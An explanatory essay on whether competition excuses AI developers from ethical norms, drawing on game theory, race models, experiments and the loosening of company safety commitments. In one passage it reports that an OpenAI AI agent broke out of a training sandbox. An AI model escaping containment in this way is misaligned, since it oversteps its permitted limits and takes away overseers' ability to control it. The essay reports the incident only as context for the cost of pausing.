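# Do ethical norms bind AI developers when competition is intense?

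## What does it mean to say that competition leaves no room for ethics?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world might need the option of slowing down to gain time. But each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", so the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole field together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports outside experts'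 explanation that a company that slows alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

A blunter version of this thought is that competition leaves no room for ethics. An ethical norm here means a standard of right conduct that applies whether or not a law or penalty backs it. Examples include the norms against deceiving people about what a product does and against exposing strangers to serious danger for one's own gain. The question is whether such norms still bind AI developers when following them could mean losing to a competitor.

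### The companies, the prize and the price of care

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin counts four at the top in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta's researchers also signed the July statement, and Chinese developers are not far behind.

These companies compete in large part for ordinary commercial rewards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic talks of a total market worth $30 trillion. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, according to Martin, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that safety concerns would delay its listing. When the heads of the big companies called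 for a slowdown that month, AI stocks fell.

Executives are driven by the size of the prize and also by the fear that second place is worth very little. Fortune (2025) traced some of Altman's urgency to Silicon Valley's winner-takes-all battles, such as Microsoft's destruction of the browser company Netscape. Governments have a similar fear, and American companies and officials most often name China as the rival. None of this makes competition bad in itself. Altman and his colleagues argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

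Care takes time because a company must finish most of the work involved before it takes the next step. Developers have to test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to behave as they intend (the field calls this alignment), and protect the files that contain it from theft. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). After one of its AI agents broke out of a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, OpenAI temporarily halted both training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted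 in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, and the length of a delay does not by itself show how many customers a company lost or how far it fell behind its competitors.

Developers that add safeguards can lose attention as well as time. OpenAI released its image generator Dall-E 2 with guardrails against abuse, and a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then drew attention away from it with a similar service that had far fewer limits. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, presented this as a sign of what was coming.

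### A prediction and a moral claim

That headline is a forecast. Its author expected the industry's pledges of responsible conduct to give way under pressure to beat the competition, because start-ups had less reputation to lose than Google or Meta, and the giants would become less cautious once they seemed to be falling behind. Someone can accept this forecast and still think the pledges are binding. "Competition leaves no room for ethics" can be a prediction that companies in a race will not follow ethical norms, or a moral claim that in a race the norms do not apply to them, or apply with less force.

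Suppose haulage customers pay by the delivery and give the contract to the fastest firm. Anyone who knows the trade can predict that drivers will skip their rest breaks. Even if that prediction is almost perfectly accurate, it is still wrong for a driver to drive a forty-tonne lorry through a town while half asleep. The people crossing the road have no share in the contract, and a tired driver is just as dangerous to them when competition is intense.

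A good explanation of why someone acted can be mistaken for a defence of the act. The philosopher Pogge (2010), answering a reader's question on this point, replied that an explanation may justify the act, excuse it, give a reason to forgive it, or do none of these.

Predictions still matter to ethics. If a rival will release a dangerous model next month whatever happens, holding back a similar one prevents less harm than it otherwise would, and that fact can count in a moral argument. But the argument also needs an ethical premise about why the rival's conduct should change a developer's own duties, and market analysis cannot supply one.

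Philosophers commonly hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a company that really could not slow down alone would have no duty to do so. The July statement claims only that companies are under "pressure". In a comment attached to it, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that no individual actor is "willing" to stop unilaterally, which describes a choice rather than an inability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used stronger wording, reporting that the signatories acknowledged no lab could "afford" to ease off. Unilateral restraint, meaning slowing down or accepting a stricter standard when rivals have not agreed to, is evidently possible in small amounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both did it in the autumn of 2026. It is much less clear whether a company could keep it up for a year and stay at the frontier, but even a company that would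 lose its position by slowing down is not thereby unable to do it.

### Justification and excuse

A company that pleads competition may be offering either of two defences, and they lead to very different places.

A justification is a reason that makes an act right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Suppose a passer-by smashes the window of a parked car to rescue a child who is collapsing from the heat. Breaking other people's windows is normally wrong, but here it is right, and we would want the next passer-by to do the same.

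An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that is still wrong. For example, a gang threatens to beat a witness, the witness lies in court, and an innocent man goes to prison. The witness should not have lied, but most of us would hesitate to condemn someone that frightened and would direct most of our anger at the gang. In *What Is an Excuse?*, the philosopher Erin Kelly treats excuses as a matter of fairness. On her account, they limit how far blame is a fitting response to wrongdoing and help settle when compassion should temper it.

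That example shows why the difference matters. The prisoner has a complaint however frightened the witness was, and the witness owes him at least the truth once the danger has passed. If a company has a justification for releasing a model with too little testing, it did nothing wrong and may do the same next quarter. If it has only an excuse, it acted wrongly, the people it endangered have a grievance, and it should look for a way out of the situation that led it to do so.

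Competition looks more like the gang's threat than like the child in the car, so it seems to give developers an excuse. But unlike the witness, who did not choose to meet the gang, AI companies chose to enter the race, and each adds to the pressure on the others. Amodei (2026) concedes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he writes that being ahead accelerates the field.

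### Two kinds of trap

How much a competitor can use competition as an excuse depends partly on the kind of situation it is in. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models that writers on the AI race often confuse.

Neither model assumes that people are wicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the point with a soldier at the battle of Delium, which Socrates recalls in Plato. If the line is going to hold, the soldier's staying makes little difference and he might die for nothing. If the line is going to break, he is even more likely to die, again for nothing. Either way he seems better off running. Every other soldier can reason in the same way, so a whole army of brave men may flee before the enemy has moved, even though each would have preferred that all stand and fight.

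The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and that Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison for less long. If both stay silent, both get a token punishment. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

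Two AI companies could face a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying gives each company the lead if its rival slows down and keeps it from losing if its rival hurries. So both hurry, and the world becomes more dangerous than either wanted.

The assurance game differs in that the players most want to cooperate with each other. Its usual illustration is the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms 2003) takes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare of her own, but gets nothing if she waits for the stag while her partner wanders off. So she is not tempted to cheat a partner she trusts, and goes after the hare only if she doubts the other will stay.

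So trust has opposite effects in the two games. In an assurance game, a player who trusts the other side to hold back will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same trust only makes her think it is safe to grab the lead, and she will hold back only if she faces a penalty or expects to meet the same rival repeatedly.

Axios and Martin both call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but the problem Martin describes fits an assurance game. He writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage, and a company that would slow down given such assurance is in an assurance game. Some of what insiders write also fits that reading. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in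 the stakes. The trillion-dollar listings support the prisoner's dilemma reading, since they reward whichever company is ahead.

Public appeals for a joint slowdown cannot show whether a company would stop if its rivals did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by continuing even if its rivals stop, but it still has every reason to sign a petition for a rule that binds everybody, because it would do better under that rule than if everyone continued. A better test would be whether a company stopped once it knew for certain that its rivals had.

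Both models also leave out third parties. They rank outcomes by how good or bad they are for the players, but the people who would live with a badly tested AI model are mostly outside the competing companies, just as the pedestrians were outside the haulage contract. A full account of why two companies hurry may therefore leave out what they owe to everyone else.

### What ethical theories look at

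To answer this question, we need a view about what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers' views on this fall roughly into four families. Suppose a company skips a month of safety testing to release a model before its rival does.

Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, counting everyone it affects. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by people's well-being. A consequentialist would ask how much harm the missing month is likely to cause, what good the early release does, and what the rival would have done otherwise.

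Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant, look at the principle on which someone acts. They would ask whether the company could want every developer to drop tests whenever a rival gets close, and whether it respects the people it puts at risk as persons with purposes of their own or merely uses them for its own ends.

Virtue ethics is about character. The right act is roughly what an honest, just and practically wise person would do in that position. The dropped month might show recklessness, greed, or possibly sound judgment under pressure. It also matters what sort of people the staff become after a few years of such decisions.

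Under contract theories, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that the people concerned would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. Thomas Hobbes based the agreement on the self-interest of people who fear one another and want a ruler to enforce their promises. In more recent versions, such as T. M. Scanlon's, the test is whether the company could defend its rule to each person who has to live with the risk.

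### Four arguments from competition

People who think that a race changes what developers may do rely on one or more of four arguments.

- **Others would do it anyway.** Somebody is going to build the technology sooner or later, so one company's refusal would prevent nothing.
- **Duties lapse when rivals ignore them.** A norm binds a company only as long as its competitors keep to it too, since nobody has to be the one who loses by behaving well.
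- **Business has its own rules.** Commerce resembles a game in which all the players accept hard tactics, so the standards of private life do not carry over to it.
- **Better us than someone worse.** If powerful AI is coming, a careful company ought to get there before a careless one or, in Amodei's version, before authoritarian states do.

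## Does competition in fact make people and companies behave worse?

All four arguments assume that competition pushes developers towards worse conduct. Two bodies of research address this assumption. Economists and game theorists have modelled races and worked out what self-interested players would do in them. Experimenters have offered volunteers money to do something harmful or risky and observed how the presence and behaviour of rivals affected their choices.

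### Race models

The best-known early model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for all the teams.

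In the model, how much risk a team will take by cutting safety depends partly on its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. The risk a team will take also depends on how widely capability varies between teams. If some teams are far more capable than others, cutting safety rarely changes who wins, but if they are nearly equal, a small cut can decide the race.

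When no team knows how capable any team is, each team's equilibrium safety level is µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the spread of capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing course alone. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero, but with five teams it is still 60%.

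More teams make things worse because a team's recklessness harms that team only when it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. Compared with a team that would have won one race in two, a team that would have won one in five has far fewer wins to ruin by cutting safety, but it gains just as much from edging ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. With two hostile teams and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The risk is also 67% if both teams' capabilities are public, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, in a later model from Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, public information is safer than private information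 unless the race is highly decisive.

The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so the two matter equally. Teams that did not mind who won would take full precautions, however many there were. The model therefore shows what happens among teams that badly want to beat each other, not that competition by itself makes teams careless.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in making their systems safe, and that the companies would need to solve the problem together.

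*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

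If more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm spends a larger part of its budget on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose, on balance, from achieving AGI. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

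In the same model, a firm has a selfish reason to go slower. If it can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more cautiously, they slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. Rivals that suspect a bluff have no reason to slow down.

More firms do not always mean more danger, however, because the effect depends on how a disaster comes about. In an earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumed that every competitor builds its own version of a technology and that disaster strikes if the least restrained version crosses some unknown threshold. A firm that is more careful than a rival then does not make disaster less likely. It only lowers its own chance of winning, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches the others. In equilibrium, all the firms are equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win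 sets the level.

In this model, two is the most dangerous number of competitors, at least as long as the firms value winning less than they fear the disaster. Further competitors make the firms more careful, because in a crowded field a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn co-wrote both models, which reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ. In both, rivals have a reason to take risks that a developer with no competitors would avoid, but a regulator can't use either model to determine whether four frontier companies are safer than eight.

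### How much of the disaster does a firm bear?

A small example shows what these results depend on. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if there is no disaster. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. Each firm that hurries adds an independent 20% risk of a disaster. A disaster costs each firm D, whoever caused it.

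If only one firm hurries, there is an 80% chance of no disaster, and the firm then wins 80% of the time. Its expected winnings are 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64, minus 0.2D for the risk of disaster. If both hurry, they avoid disaster 64% of the time and are equally likely to win, so each expects 32 minus 0.36D.

| What the two firms do | What the firm expects | If D = 50 | If D = 80 | If D = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
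| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It hurries, its rival is careful | 64 − 0.2D | 54 | 48 | 40 |
| It is careful, its rival hurries | 16 − 0.2D | 6 | 0 | −8 |
| Both hurry | 32 − 0.36D | 14 | 3.2 | −11.2 |

If its rival is careful, a firm gains by hurrying when D is below 70, because 64 − 0.2D is then more than 50. If its rival hurries, the firm gains by hurrying when D is below 100, because 32 − 0.36D is then more than 16 − 0.2D.

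If D is below 70, each firm does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With D at 50, both firms hurry and each expects 14, though each would get 50 if both took care. Between 70 and 100, each firm does best by doing what the other does, which makes it an assurance game. Above 100, taking care is better whatever the rival does, so hurrying is a mistake even on selfish grounds.

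In the assurance game, a firm with D at 80 should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 62% chance that its rival will be. With D at 90, a 29% chance is enough. The assurance game also covers the range of D in which a credible promise to be careful changes the rival's choice. Below 70, the rival would take advantage of the promise. Firms in the Chicago model can slow down by degrees, which lets promises work in more cases. When D is between about 89 and 100, both firms expect to lose if they both hurry, but either would expect to lose more by being careful alone.

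Only D changes between the columns of the table, while the prize, the odds and the rival stay the same. A firm that says "We cannot slow down alone" is therefore making a claim about how much of a disaster it expects to bear itself, as well as about its competitors. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is based on a similar idea and has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

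D is only the firm's own loss. Suppose a disaster costs each firm 50 and everyone else 10,000. A firm that hurries while its rival is careful gains 4 but exposes outsiders to an expected loss of 2,000. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a firm imposes on others and does not bear itself. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* stresses that the usual case for competition, Adam Smith's "invisible hand", depends on there being no externalities. A company that counted the outsiders' losses as its own would have a D far above 100 and would be careful whatever its rival did, so on these numbers it faces a dilemma only because it gives so little weight to other people.

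Real companies' D is hard to estimate. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so its business losses are capped, and the cap is lower for a start-up than for Google. The people who run the company could also die in the worst cases, which can make them more careful. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of igniting the atmosphere. Compton later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

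Experts on AI think the losses would fall largely on outsiders. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them over several rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The panel rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 AI risks and estimated a 16.6% chance that they would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are expert opinions, not measured frequencies. The panel also judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

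D can also change during a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. So a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game as the technology gets more dangerous.

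The two firms may still fail to stop. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends after a limited distance. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage, and both may carry on until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh start from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed. Like a public appeal for a joint slowdown, such an answer does not reveal which game a firm is in, because a firm with a D of 50 would give it as readily as one with a D of 80.

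### Prices and scruples

Competition can also push out good conduct when there is no race to be first. The economist Andrei Shleifer described how in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). A factory that employs children has lower costs and can cut its prices. Its competitors must then employ children too or lose customers. Bribing a customs officer works the same way, because a firm that pays less duty can undersell one that pays in full. This can happen without anyone's values changing, because owners who refuse to employ children may go out of business.

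Shleifer did not conclude that competition is bad for morals in the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for decent conduct, both as customers and as voters. For example, parents who earn enough do not send their children to work.

Frontier AI companies only partly fit this account. Competition puts the most pressure on ethical conduct where profits are thin and customers cannot tell one firm's products from another's. A company that can raise billions from investors can afford to forgo some profit on ethical grounds, and business customers may want a model that behaves predictably. Shleifer's remedy fits even less well, because rising incomes take decades to change what people demand, and the leading AI companies are only a few months apart in development.

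### Mice, money and operations

Shleifer's factory owners keep their values, but more disturbingly, competition might change what people are willing to do. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) describes the most famous experiment on this, in which people in Bonn chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that were due to die, and the experimenters bought and cared for any that participants saved. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some then decided alone, while others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Others traded in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

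About 46% of those who decided alone let a mouse die for €10. In the larger market, about 76% were willing to do so for that sum or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards. Within months, Breyer and Weimann (2013) replied in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results support the opposite conclusion.

A more specific problem was that people who decided alone did so once, while the traders went through ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich. Students could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some students bargained with a partner and others decided alone. In each group, some did this once and others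 ten times. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to judge taking the money socially inappropriate, so the choice clearly had a moral side.

Bartling and colleagues found the same gap as Falk and Szech when they compared a single private decision with ten rounds of trading, but it was caused by repetition, not the market. Part of the reason may be that, like Falk and Szech, they used each person's lowest price across the ten rounds, so someone who held out nine times and gave in once counted as willing. This is a harsh measure of a person's values, but it may suit dangerous technology, because a frontier company decides how much testing is enough for one model after another, and one careless release could be enough to cause harm.

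Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir also studied the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), they let participants take a selfish action and varied whether another participant could take it if they declined. Where a social norm clearly condemned the action, a possible replacement made no difference. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. The excuse's influence therefore seems to depend on how settled the norm is. Most people in business know that they should not lie to customers, but there is much less agreement on how many weeks of testing a new AI model needs, so one would expect the excuse to have more influence on decisions about testing.

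Each of these studies depends on one team's idea of what counts as competition and moral behaviour. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Competition and moral behavior* by inviting research teams to submit designs. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time and randomly assigned each of 18,123 online participants to the competitive or non-competitive version of one design.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations. If you picked one person who had competed and one who had not at random, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Of the 45 designs, seven gave at least suggestive evidence of harm in the main standardised analysis, two gave equally clear evidence of improvement, and 36 were inconclusive. The half of the designs that other researchers had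 rated highest for quality showed no convincing average effect.

Results also varied between designs more than chance can explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. So the details of a competition matter more than the fact that people are competing, and the mouse evidence alone can't support a general claim about markets and morals.

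### A simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closest to the situation of AI developers. They paired volunteers online to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

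The main analysis covered 338 people. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a set of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. If a rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were roughly twice as high. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. The effect only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and missed it in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they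 found these patterns after the fact and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

The experiment's design limits what it can show about ethics. Every participant had a rival, and with no group developing the technology alone for comparison, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. It also tested prudence more than conscience, because the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas in the experiments with mice and leprosy patients the harm fell on others.

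Even so, one result suggests that self-interest may not be enough to restrain a race. In the researchers' simplified version of the game, the only stable strategy under the 90% risk is to start safe and then copy the rival, yet participants chose unsafe development more than half the time. In the worked example, a firm with a D above 100 is careful because it has calculated what is in its interest. People in a race may not make that calculation, or may care about winning for its own sake, which is close to what the Oxford model calls enmity.

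### From volunteers to frontier companies

A £2 prize is tiny compared with the value of a trillion-dollar company, and it is not obvious whether higher stakes would make people behave better or worse. Turning down €10 to save a mouse means giving up little money, while a company that gives up its lead may lose most of its value, so these experiments probably understate the temptation. But the harm is also vastly greater, and executives have months to consider it with the help of safety researchers, while volunteers in the simulated race had two minutes per move.

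The volunteers were also anonymous strangers, whereas the few frontier companies face the same rivals repeatedly, and journalists and regulators watch them. Having a reputation to protect should make the companies behave better than the volunteers did. However, the players in the simulated race saw every choice their rival made, including the safe ones. AI companies see each other's releases at once but learn much less about the tests behind them, so they can match a rival's speed more easily than its care.

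The race models apply better to AI developers than the behavioural experiments do, because they assume only that a firm responds to rewards and losses. They predict haste when the prize for being ahead is very large and most of the damage would fall on outsiders, as is the case at the frontier. The 45 experimental designs give much weaker support to the broader idea that competition corrupts people, and an average shift of 0.086 standard deviations in volunteers' behaviour could not explain much about an industry.

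But these experiments randomly assigned volunteers to conditions, so they could not have detected competition changing a company's behavior by changing who works there. Investors and boards choose who runs an AI company, and they may prefer someone more determined to win than the average volunteer. Employees who object can resign, which leaves fewer people to object next time. A company could therefore become more reckless over several years without anyone in it changing their values. In Shleifer's example, scrupulous factory owners similarly disappear from the market without giving up their principles.

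## Which ethical commitments have AI companies kept, weakened or dropped?

Frontier AI companies have published ethical commitments since 2018, and several of those commitments have become harder to keep. When companies changed one, they usually gave reasons, so we can check how often they cited competition.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory when it published its charter in April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

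Unlike most later commitments, this promise requires more of OpenAI, not less, when a rival pulls ahead. Since 2018, OpenAI has grown into a company preparing to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion, and giving up the race would cost its investors enormous sums. But it can go on racing Anthropic and Google without clearly breaking its word, because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, close enough to AGI, and ahead. The American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is easy to dispute who is ahead. If the employees who signed the July 2026 statement are right that the companies may be close to automating AI research, the two-year condition no longer looks remote.

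### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles for its AI work, including a list of applications it would not pursue. Among them were weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

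Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports goals including national security.

Google gave competition between countries as a reason for dropping the pledge. Hassabis and Manyika did not write that Google would lose to another company if it kept the pledge, but commercial rivals had already loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. Google may have wanted the same customers, although it did not say so.

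The 2018 pledge had lost Google contracts but had not slowed its work, so dropping it did little to help Google build better models sooner. The argument from democracy is also more a justification than an excuse. If companies in democracies ought to help their governments lead in AI, then such work is right in itself, and the pledge was too broad from the start.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

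Since 2023 companies have put many of their promises into safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas of dangerous capability, one of them biological and chemical, and makes release depend on whether its safeguards are strong enough.

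Under the second version, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

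These conditions don't let a company simply copy the least careful developer in the market, but they still allow it to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. Determined criminals will use the rival's model. OpenAI could then argue that lowering its figure to 60% adds little to the overall risk and still leaves it the safer of the two. If a third company follows the same reasoning and chooses 50%, the whole industry moves towards the level of its least careful member, although every company except the rival has kept to its rules.

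Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The Decoder noted that the new framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The clause is explicitly tied to competition, since it makes a rival's conduct the condition for loosening the rules. It permits weaker safeguards but does not itself weaken them. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI instead required stronger safeguards for its Astra model, the first it had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

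That document still linked to the framework announcement of April 2025, so the clause had survived until then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework after Astra came near the critical threshold. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for applying the rules, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

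### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise and later gave the most detailed explanation for dropping it. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. The idea came from work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states in advance which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous. METR already expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

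Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models capable of catastrophic damage unless safety and security measures would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the measures were not ready in time.

The promise was always less firm than it sounded. A footnote to the first version said Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Few outsiders seem to have read them that way, and Anthropic did not correct the impression.

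Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. Many of the stronger measures it had planned for more dangerous models became "industry-wide recommendations", including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic also added duties to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to report regularly on the risks of its models.

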